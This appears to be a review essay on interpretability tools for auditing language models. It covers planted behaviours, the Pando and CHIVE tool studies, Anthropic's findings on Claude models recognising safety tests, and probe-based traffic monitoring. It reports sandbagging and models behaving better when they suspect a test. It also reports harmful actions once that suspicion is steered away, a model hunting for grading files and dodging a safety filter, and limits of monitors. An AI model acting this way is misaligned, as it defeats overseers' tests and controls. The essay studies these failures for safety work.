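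The researchers tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they knew the answers. Cedar and Oak had prominent features for programming errors, hedging and refusals, which might have raised suspicion. But the most active feature in the original Llama model during the tests was also about refusing unethical requests, although the model refused nothing. An investigator could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over whether sparse autoencoders would have helped.

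### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

These results matter for real audits only if tools that find planted behaviours also find behaviours that arise in ordinary training. Planting usually involves brief extra training on one narrow subject, which may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. If so, auditing games make white-box tools look better than they are.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They taught small language models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in any discussion of the military. They planted each habit using seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that the resulting models showed the habit about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool exposed the habit should then come from the training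 method.

They found large differences between the methods. In the most realistic one, they altered part of the data from the model's original training, so that it learned the habit along with everything else. Activation oracles identified the habit in these models 10.8% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% across all seven methods. The researchers also passed the habit on indirectly by training new models on the first set's responses, and the oracles identified it in these an average of 16.3% of the time. The realistic method usually produced models that were hard to read, but the ranking of the other methods changed with the habit, the tool and the original model.

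A common remedy is to mix unrelated material into the training data, which should make the planted behaviour less conspicuous. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour harder to find in two cases, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. AuditBench used such a mixture for its models trained on conversations, but these results give little reason to think that the mixture made those models more realistic.

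The study used models with about a billion parameters, roughly a seventieth of the size of AuditBench's, and the habits planted in them were much simpler than deception. Still, its results fit AuditBench's finding that success depends heavily on how a model acquired its behaviour. The tools generally worked best when Szablewski and colleagues compared each model with the version from before the habit was planted. Outside auditors of a leading model often have no clean earlier version, so their task is probably harder than the experiments imply.

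Planting a behaviour can also introduce accidental faults. Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 of the agent's investigations and found that in about 20% the model under investigation had continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. An error in the training data caused this, and nearly all of the affected models had received the stronger training against confession. The researchers corrected the error, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If they had missed it, the fault could have distracted the agent and made concealment look more effective than it was.

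Natural misbehaviour may be easier or harder to detect than planted misbehaviour. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform by reflex, so the models didn't need to reason about when to do it. A model that chose to fail a test without such training might have to reason about the decision, and an auditor could look for signs of that in its written reasoning or its activations. But such a model might also adapt to the audit and resist attempts to bring out its abilities.

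*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes choosing model organisms by measures of realism as well as by how strongly they show the planted behaviour. In models trained on medical questions, these measures correlated with audit results, but the study did not show that greater realism caused the differences in those results. It also warns that researchers could optimise a model for the measures without making it more realistic.

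For now, a developer choosing an auditing tool should give most weight to results that hold across several ways of planting a behaviour, and none of AuditBench's white-box tools has such results. Even success in several games may not carry over to other tasks. Anthropic tested three tools chosen because they had helped in earlier games, and none predicted a model's behaviour better than transcripts alone.

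## Predicting a model's behaviour better than by questioning it

Suppose a language model advises people on which cars to buy, and an auditor wants to know what drives its advice. She can show it some cars and ask for its reasons. If it recommends a car because the car is used, and says so, she learns nothing new from a readout of its activations that points to the car's condition. She needs the readout only if the model gives no reasons or false ones.

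Many tests of interpretability tools do not separate these cases. An investigator with a sparse autoencoder may find a behaviour that another investigator misses, even though a better question would also have exposed it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. The tool appears to have supplied information from inside the model when it has only made up for weak questioning. Results from AuditBench support this concern, since better ways of questioning helped far more than white-box tools.

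### A limit on what a readout can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a readout can improve predictions of a model's yes-or-no answers. Let D be the record of questions and answers so far, V the model's own explanation, W the readout, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets. Then:

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

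The last term, I, measures how much the readout W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already has D, V and X. The gain in accuracy is at most the square root of I/2, so it is zero if the readout adds nothing to what the auditor has learned by asking.

The formula measures information in nats. The answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely provides 0.69 nats. If a readout adds 0.005 nats, it can raise accuracy by at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

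A readout that provides 0.005 nats, less than 1% of the information in a full answer, can improve an auditor's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Suppose she thinks "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and the readout moves her estimate for "yes" to 55% half of the time and 45% the other half. The readout has provided almost exactly 0.005 nats, and she will now be right 55% of the time instead of 50%. But if she starts at 80% and the readout moves her to 75% or 85%, she predicts "yes" either way and her accuracy doesn't improve. The upper limit on the accuracy gain is also uninformative for readouts that provide much more information. At 0.5 nats it allows a gain of 50 points, which is the most anyone could gain on a yes-or-no question.

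Like Guo and colleagues' theorem, the limit applies only to ideal reasoners. A real auditor who overlooks a pattern in the model's answers could gain more from the tool than the limit allows, so experiments need a strong comparison group that works without the tool.

### Hidden rules with true and false explanations

Zhong and colleagues built such an experiment from 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They trained each copy to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input listed ten facts about a car, a film or a request that might violate a policy, and the tree used one to four of them. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

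A third of the models learned to give the true reasons after their answer, and another third learned to give only the answer. The rest learned to give confident reasons based on a different rule, which shared no facts with the real one.

The investigator, GPT-5.1, saw ten inputs with the model's answers and at most one other kind of information about the same inputs. It wrote its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 used that guess to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. The table shows how often these predictions were correct.

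| What the investigator had besides ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

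Plain gradients and relevance patching are gradient-based feature attributions, which work backwards through the network to calculate how strongly each fact affects the answer. Relevance patching changes some rules of the calculation to make the scores more reliable. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another as the model produces its answer.

Asking the models for their reasons predicted their behaviour better than any tool did when those reasons were true. When the models gave misleading reasons or none, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points compared with using the examples alone. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain. Each figure has a 90% margin of error of about two points, but comparisons between the methods are more precise than this margin suggests because all of them were tested on the same models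 and inputs.

However, a simple program did nearly as well without looking inside the models. It generated 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples, and took a majority vote. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with misleading ones, 0.2 points below relevance patching. The program had an advantage because it searched only decision trees, and the rule was one. Even so, its success suggests that gradients helped partly because the investigator learned too little from its examples.

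Gradients were better at showing which facts mattered than at revealing the full rule. For models without explanations, 90% of the facts the investigator named using relevance patching were in the rule, compared with 69% when it had only examples. The investigator still had to work out the thresholds, and with four-fact rules its accuracy was only 61% with the tool and 57% without it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's sex at all may care more about the first result.

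### Why only the gradients helped

Zhong and colleagues examined why each tool's scores varied from one fact to another. Whether the fact was in the rule explained 56% of the variation for relevance patching, but about 2% or less for the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. Almost half of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was scored, because the original language model assigns some words a higher probability than others.

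One model answered yes for used cars and no for new ones, and nothing else affected its answer. A version of the sparse autoencoder tool showed strongly active features for the car's condition, but also for its model year and brand. All three were in the input, and the investigator could not tell which one the model was using. Relevance patching gave condition the highest score, but price scored almost as high.

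A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in the input, so it comes close to testing what would happen if a fact were different. But an auditor who can query the model freely could run that test directly by changing one fact at a time. Zhong and colleagues did this to establish which facts mattered, trying 10,000 values for each. Their investigator, however, could not choose its inputs. Relevance patching helped most when the investigator had few examples, raising accuracy by about 10 points when it had only three. Relevance patching may therefore be most useful to an auditor who has access to a model's weights but can see only a few of its decisions.

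The other tools may also have performed worse because the models were damaged. *How to train your model organism* finds that the Pando models lost some of their ability to hold a conversation, and that some gave no reasons when asked. After 80 of them were retrained on pairs of better and worse answers, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to treat Pando's result for the logit lens as final.

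### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested white-box tools on behaviours that arose in ordinary training. The paper's system, CHIVE, gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause, and collects 30 new responses to each edited version.

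In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by its first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30. With "upper" and "lower", it appeared in 57%. Gemma evidently relied more on the names than on the arithmetic. The error was just as common when Gemma was given the function alone, so the rest of the script did not cause it.

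Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and discarded the cases in between. The gap helps because, with 30 responses before and after the edit, chance can easily throw off the measured change by 13 points. Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so that claim counted as true. The false claims were also plausible, since the investigator had thought each one worth testing.

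A second AI agent, the predictor, then read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. A tool that explains a behaviour should help the predictor anticipate what the model will do when the input changes.

The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, which shows how well each predictor ranked true claims above false ones.

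| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The researchers also found no improvement with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering. They varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text each call covered, and had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the prompts for each tool, but none of these changes helped.

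### Readouts that left out the cause

The readouts usually described both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues found that the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every word in the conversation, instead of only those the predictor had selected, raised the share to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared more often, for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But adding them to the predictor's estimates raised the AUC by only 0.001, so the conversation seems to have already contained nearly all the information in these clues.

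The predictor often treated the lack of a stated cause as evidence that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

Two cases from earlier runs show how this could help or mislead. In the first, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that cannot generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor had to judge whether a reminder that chatbots must reply in natural language would change this advice. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished between models that can and cannot write, and the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of the chance of a change from 50% to 25%. In the second, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals and chose the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned, copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool.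 The descriptions listed famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had picked xqc for his fame and wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same tools do better in auditing games. A model trained to keep a secret word often has that word in its activations when it appears nowhere in the conversation, so an investigator can look for a word that seems unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, which the activations represent along with many other things. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar argument formally. Under its definition, a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the conversation only if the activations contain something that the input lacks,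 such as a secret learned in training.

### Follow-up studies

Later work is broadly consistent with this account, although no independent team seems to have repeated the CHIVE comparison. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on models with narrow extra training, natural-language autoencoders scored well above an agent that could only question the model.

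Bazzani and Mossing studied natural behaviour in a simpler setting. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen chose a wrong answer, a judge used an autoencoder's description of Qwen's activations to decide whether the mark had influenced it. Giving the autoencoder activations from more layers and earlier words, and rewarding accurate claims, improved its results on most of their other tests but not on this one. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done if its input had been different. The study is not fully independent support, because Bazzani had trained one of the autoencoders used in CHIVE and did this later work in an Anthropic programme.

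Their study also suggests that readouts are less useful to a more capable auditor. Qwen3-8B could identify a writer's native language, or the period of a book, more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. But Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. CHIVE's predictors were far more capable than the models they studied, so they may have had little to learn from the readouts. An auditor of a leading model would not have this advantage in capability.

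### When an auditor cannot run the changed prompt

The tool comparisons in Pando and CHIVE used models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, so they do not show how well the tools work on the largest models. CHIVE tested only tools that read activations. It did not include gradient-based attribution, the only kind of white-box tool that helped in Pando, and it excluded steering and other changes to activations because these could imitate the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) studies such changes and finds that making a model's activations closely match those from a different prompt may not reproduce the behaviour.

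Nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would do on CHIVE, but there was at least a little room for improvement. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims with known results. It then predicted the effects of edits on its own behaviour about as well as Opus 4.8 did, and slightly better on a larger set of claims that included vaguer ones. A different model trained on the same data did equally well, so Qwen3-8B's success probably did not come from special access to its own workings.

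The most obvious limitation is that an auditor with access to a model does not need to predict the effect of an edit, because she can run the edited prompt 30 times and count the results. A complete CHIVE investigation costs only one or two dollars in fees for the AI investigator. For questions like the one about parameter names, running the edited prompt is cheaper and more reliable than interpreting activations.

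An auditor cannot always rerun an AI agent with an edited input, because the agent may have acted on outside systems that have since changed or would be dangerous to touch again. She may also not know which edit to try. Interpretability readouts could suggest one, though Karvonen and colleagues doubt that auditors often need this help. They described four behaviours whose causes researchers had found with natural-language autoencoders, including Claude's replies in the wrong language, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For each behaviour, both models had the right cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But guessing that training data is faulty is easier than finding the faulty examples, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made their descriptions more revealing.

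The hardest case is a cause that no edit to the prompt can cleanly remove. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model behaved well in a safety test because it recognised the test without saying so. She can make the prompt look more realistic, but she may miss the clue that the model noticed, and her edits may change the task in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues argue that if tools fail where researchers can check the answer, that is a bad sign for cases where they can't. Their explanation of the failure leaves some hope that a readout might reveal an unstated suspicion of being tested, since the suspicion, like a secret word, may appear in the activations but not in the conversation. The auditor would still need to know whether the suspicion caused the good behaviour, and the readouts in CHIVE almost never supplied that kind of information.

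## Deciding whether to release a frontier model

A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model behaved much better in safety tests than earlier models, but it also remarked more often that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers found signs of this recognition in the model's activations. When they suppressed those signs and repeated the tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. This result was a reason to trust the tests less, but Anthropic didn't mention it when explaining why it released the model. The company's later documents show a clearer effect of interpretability on training than on release decisions.

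### Good behaviour from a suspicious model

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and safety that a developer publishes with the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on misaligned behaviour, which includes helping users do harm and taking harmful actions unasked. In the automated audits behind these scores, one Claude model acted out hundreds of scenarios and another graded the replies. But in about 13% of the audit conversations, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because the scenario looked like a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute also found, in its own scenarios, that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it was in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1.

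A frontier model's safety test scores may overstate how safe it is with real users, even if researchers discard every conversation in which the model mentions a test.

Anthropic investigated this without using the model's activations by adding a filter that stopped the auditor from sending obviously unrealistic messages. The filter reduced signs of test recognition by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. But it could not remove subtler clues, so Anthropic also tried to remove the recognition itself.

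### Finding the recognition

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on Sonnet 4.5's activations and used it to compare an early version of the model with the final one. For each set of prompts, they ranked the features by how much their activation had increased between the two versions. In tests that tempt a model to misbehave, the ten largest increases included features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". In one set of tests, the researchers measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so the increases could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about being in a test.

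The labels deserve some caution. People replaced the automatic labels for these features with their own, and the same top-ten lists included features for word fragments and programming syntax. A feature that is active on fabricated text is also not quite the same as a belief that "this is a test of me".

A second method supported the finding. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score. The researchers exaggerated the difference between the new model's scores and an older model's:

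amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the word "test" scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, then with α = 1 its amplified score is 3. The amplified model identified tests more frequently, and often earlier in its replies, including in a case where the normal model had not mentioned a test. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have been close to stating a suspicion that its normal replies left out.

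Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* suggests that the model learned during training to recognise when it was being tested. The UK institute's results support a weaker claim, because the model did about as well as earlier models when testers asked it directly to tell tests from real use. Anthropic thinks the ability may have existed early in training and later become more prominent.

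### Suppressing the recognition

Anthropic then used steering to suppress 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional". Subtracting the activations for the second sentence from those for the first gives a direction that should represent fictionality. The researchers steered the model away from these directions at every word, choosing the strength by hand so that the effect was large but the text stayed coherent.

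The main tests were honeypots, scenarios that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

| Test | Normal model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | mostly 0–5%, at most 8–9% | about 11% |
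| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | at most a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

The researchers also suppressed ten random features with the same strength, and this produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots. The increase was therefore not just an effect of disturbing the model's activations.

Anthropic concludes that test recognition accounts for some, but not all, of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models. The share depends on the test. In the sabotage test, suppressing test recognition closed only a small fraction of the gap between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. In the honeypots, suppressing the most damaging of 14 directions closed about three-quarters of the gap or more, and with only 100 prompts, the resulting rate of 9% is statistically indistinguishable from Sonnet 4's 11%. Although this is the worst result among the 14 directions,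 it weakens the reassurance in Anthropic's observation that the suppressed model still did no worse than Sonnet 4, more so for the honeypots than for the sabotage test.

The team repeated the experiment with 50 scenarios from the automated audits. In one, the model ran mining equipment and learned that toxic runoff was reaching three villages. Normally it identified the scenario as a test and refused to take part. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production as reports of poisoned villagers came in. Across the scenarios, suppressing some directions made the model more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with leading scenarios. It did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own, and it scored no worse overall than Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1.

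Steering shows that a representation can affect a model's behaviour when it is artificially changed, but not how much it affects behaviour without steering. To investigate this, the researchers took 1,000 honeypot responses from the early version and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the suspicious features only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned. This result may understate the features' importance, because all the prompts came from one kind of test and the features may have been active in most of them.

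### Why Anthropic released the model

According to the card's abstract, the testing as a whole informed the release. But the section on the release decision discusses only dangerous capabilities, and doesn't mention test recognition or the interpretability work. Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than earlier models under Anthropic's policy. The company could not rule out that the model needed the third level of safeguards, so it applied that level as a precaution.

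The suppression experiment could still have affected the decision, since Anthropic might have delayed the release if the experiment had produced misaligned actions in half of the honeypots. But the company did not publish a threshold for delaying release, so readers can't tell whether any result would have led to a delay. It did conclude that its tests needed to be more realistic, and it recommended that developers examine models' internals as a standard part of pre-release testing.

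In the system card for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic declined to publish full results from a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Willison. Haiku had often mentioned that it was in a test, and the company expected that it had recognised the other scenarios as tests without saying so. Haiku's remarks were enough to discredit the results, but what the company expected about the other scenarios resembles what the work on Sonnet 4.5 had suggested.

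Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on later models. For Claude Opus 4.6, it found modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. The company describes this as a trend to watch closely.

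Anthropic's stated reasons for release decisions are still mostly about capability. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic considered the model its best aligned and rated the risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also rates this risk as very low, on the grounds that the model is no more capable overall than an existing public model, shows no new worrying tendencies, and has no covert abilities that change the assessment. The analysis of the model's activations appears in a section on the assessment's reliability, which suggests that Anthropic now uses such analysis mainly to check its behavioural tests.

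### Faults found during training

Interpretability is more likely to have changed how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview. The model learned partly by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, and researchers regularly sampled records of these attempts. They chose sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress, and flagged a record if one of these features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. A Claude model then grouped the flagged records and discarded harmless cases, such as fiction about a deceitful character. People read the most worrying groups.

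In one flagged record, the model searched a computer for files about how its work would be graded. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model planned this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represented as moral.

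Anthropic states that it "sometimes mitigated training issues" found in this way, so by its account an interpretability tool led to action. It doesn't list the issues it fixed or compare the method with an ordinary review of the text. Someone reading the first record would probably have noticed the search for grading files without the tool. They would more likely have missed the emptied files, because emptying them looks like a sensible workaround.

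Anthropic sensibly did not use the features directly as a training signal. A model trained to keep a feature inactive might learn to misbehave without activating it, and researchers could then no longer rely on that feature to detect misbehavior.

### Reading a model's intentions

Early versions of Mythos Preview also misbehaved while Anthropic's staff were using them. In one case, the model used a forbidden method to get the exact answer to an estimation question, then reasoned that the answer it submitted should not be too accurate. Features associated with concealment and manipulation were active during such episodes. In the introduction to its safety findings, Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model knew it was deceiving people.

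The introduction gives a stronger impression of deliberate deceit than the detailed analysis of what appears to be one of these cases does. A safety filter had stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission setting in a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then wrote the script so that a user could add the setting later. Features for secrecy and evasion were active. But the output of a tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate, and the researchers concluded that the features tracked the evasion of a check, not a belief that evading it was wrong.

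The model's actions were already visible in the logs, so interpretability only helped to explain them. The explanation could have affected the remedy, since a model that misunderstands a rule may need clearer instructions, while one that knowingly breaks it needs different training. Anthropic changed the training several times with these behaviours in mind, but it doesn't attribute the changes to what interpretability showed about the model's intentions. It made a similar finding about the later Mythos 5, which it also released. According to Anthropic's interpretability analyses, that model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

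In February 2026, Anthropic allowed widespread internal use of an early version of Mythos Preview after a 24-hour safety review. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial wiki page, describes a review team that included interpretability researchers and ran about a dozen checks. The model passed, but staff later observed a few dozen significant incidents, mostly with early versions. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not know how risky these versions were when it approved them. The episode shows that the review as a whole was too reassuring, but it is not evidence that the interpretability tools failed, because the wiki doesn't describe what the interpretability researchers found.

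### Findings sorted by their effect

The table sorts the findings by their apparent effect, including the earlier case of Claude Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language.

| Apparent effect | Finding | Tool | What behaviour had already shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed training | Faults in how Mythos Preview was learning | Sparse-autoencoder features | The actions were in the records, but perhaps not all looked suspicious |
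| Identified data to repair | Faulty translations behind Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language | Natural-language autoencoder | The symptom, but not its cause |
| Lowered confidence in safety tests | Test recognition made Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 behave better in some tests | Sparse-autoencoder features (Sonnet 4.5) and steering (both) | Both models sometimes mentioned tests |
| Kept a concern under observation | Sonnet 5's activations largely separate tests from real use | Analysis of internal representations | The model mentioned tests more often than earlier ones |
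| Reported only | Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 represented some actions as transgressive | Sparse-autoencoder features and written descriptions (Mythos Preview), unspecified analyses (Mythos 5) | Logs had revealed similar actions |

Although the Sonnet 4.5 finding weakened the case for trusting the test scores, it could also have raised confidence in the model. Anthropic's researchers had feared that the model's good behaviour might disappear if it didn't recognise that it was being tested, but most of that behaviour remained.

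None of these findings is among the reasons Anthropic gives for releasing or withholding Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview or Opus 5. By contrast, its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers to Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. That uncertainty came from the models' behavior rather than from a reading of their activations.

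All of these documents come from Anthropic, so they don't show whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI use interpretability in the same way. In its 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its work on the model was the first examination of a frontier model's internals before release.

### Did suppression remove only the suspicion?

When a model misbehaves after steering, the steering may have removed its suspicion that it was being tested, or it may have damaged something else. In one honeypot, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about the deletion, which was unusual for that kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, and it can't rule out that some of the directions combined test recognition with ethical behaviour. But it says the paired sentences mention nothing good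 or bad, and that random features had no such effect.

The random features are a useful but inconclusive control, because a random feature may have little to do with the scenario, whereas "fake or suspicious content" could help a model recognise a fraudster as well as a test. In the passage about Opus 4.6 quoted by thezvi, Anthropic itself suggests that suspicion may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would also protect real users. thezvi comments that this should not be very difficult to test.

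One way to find out which test scores are the better guide to real use would be to suppress the same directions while the model answers requests known to come from real attackers. If the model became more compliant with those requests too, the directions would represent a general defence, and the original scores would be the better guide. If suppression changed behaviour only in artificial tests, the scores obtained with suppression would be better.

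Anthropic has other evidence that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour was real. The model behaved similarly in tests and in trial use, and in many less obvious scenarios it never mentioned a test. In his review *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, thezvi finds this kind of evidence fairly persuasive because the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use. A reader replying to the review on the forum LessWrong objected that a scheming model would usually misbehave only very rarely. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to interpretability work that examines only a sample of conversations.

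### Judging one's own tools

Anthropic built the models, chose the features, set the steering strength and interpreted the results. Its own models also did much of the testing and grading. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, warns that agreement among evaluators from the same model family may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated how much Opus 4.8 recognized that it was being tested, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

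The UK institute and the non-profit Apollo Research both tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Apollo found strategic deception in none of its tasks, compared with up to 12% for other models. These groups reported on the model's behaviour, so their results can't confirm what Anthropic's researchers inferred from its activations. An outside team would need access to those activations, or to detailed records, to check the inferences.

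Anthropic publishes results that weaken its case, such as the weak predictions from the suspicious features and the financial-crimes test in which suppression changed nothing. This makes its findings more credible but doesn't show what the company would have decided without them.

### A record that an outsider could check

A company could answer that question by having its reviewers write down their conclusions before and after they see any interpretability results. An outside auditor could hold the first version so that nobody could revise it. The entries below are invented.

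| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Release now | Release after two more weeks of testing |
| Chance of a serious incident in the first three months | 5% | 15% |
| Training faults to repair | 12 | 16 |

This record would show that the tools had changed the reviewers' estimate. To tell whether the change was an improvement, the auditor would have to compare both estimates with what happened. A simple score is the square of the difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, counting an incident as 1 and no incident as 0. Lower scores are better. If no incident occurred, the first estimate would score 0.05² = 0.0025 and the second 0.15² = 0.0225. If one did occur, they would score about 0.90 and 0.72. One release is weak evidence of which estimate was better, but average scores over many releases could show whether interpretability made the reviewers'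 forecasts more accurate. "Serious incident" would have to be defined in advance, and the auditor would have to allow for any extra safeguards that the second estimate had prompted.

Training faults would be easier to study because a company has thousands of training records. It could randomly assign some reviewers to read the text alone and others to read it with the active features marked, then count the real faults each group finds in the same amount of time.

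## Monitoring live traffic with probes

In the settings so far, a person decided what to do with a tool's output. In the sandbagging game, investigators did not act on a probe reading that pointed to the right model. But a company whose model handles millions of conversations a day cannot have people read them all, so it sets a threshold in advance, and software blocks a conversation, escalates it for a closer check or lets it through. Google, Anthropic and the Japanese internet company Rakuten have used probes for this. The clearest benefit is low cost. Probes detect misuse about as well as some language-model classifiers do, but when misuse is rare, most of their alerts are false.

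### Training a probe

A developer starts with labelled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used 1,928 short requests for help with cyberattacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 longer malicious conversations. They ran each one through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations from a layer halfway through the network. This gives a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, for every token. The simplest kind of probe is a weighted sum of these numbers:

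score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The score is in log-odds, so 0 means a 50% probability of misuse. Training adjusts the weights and the constant b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The language model does not change. More elaborate probes apply a small neural network before computing this sum. Because results vary with the random starting weights, Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times and kept the version that did best on a separate set of prompts.

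The developer also has to turn thousands of token scores into one decision. In an invented example, a prompt has 1,000 tokens, nearly all of which score −2, and the system flags anything above 0.

| How the probe combines scores | Ten harmful tokens in a row, each scoring +4 | One stray harmless token scoring +4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.94, let through | −1.99, let through |
| Highest single token | +4, flagged | +4, flagged |
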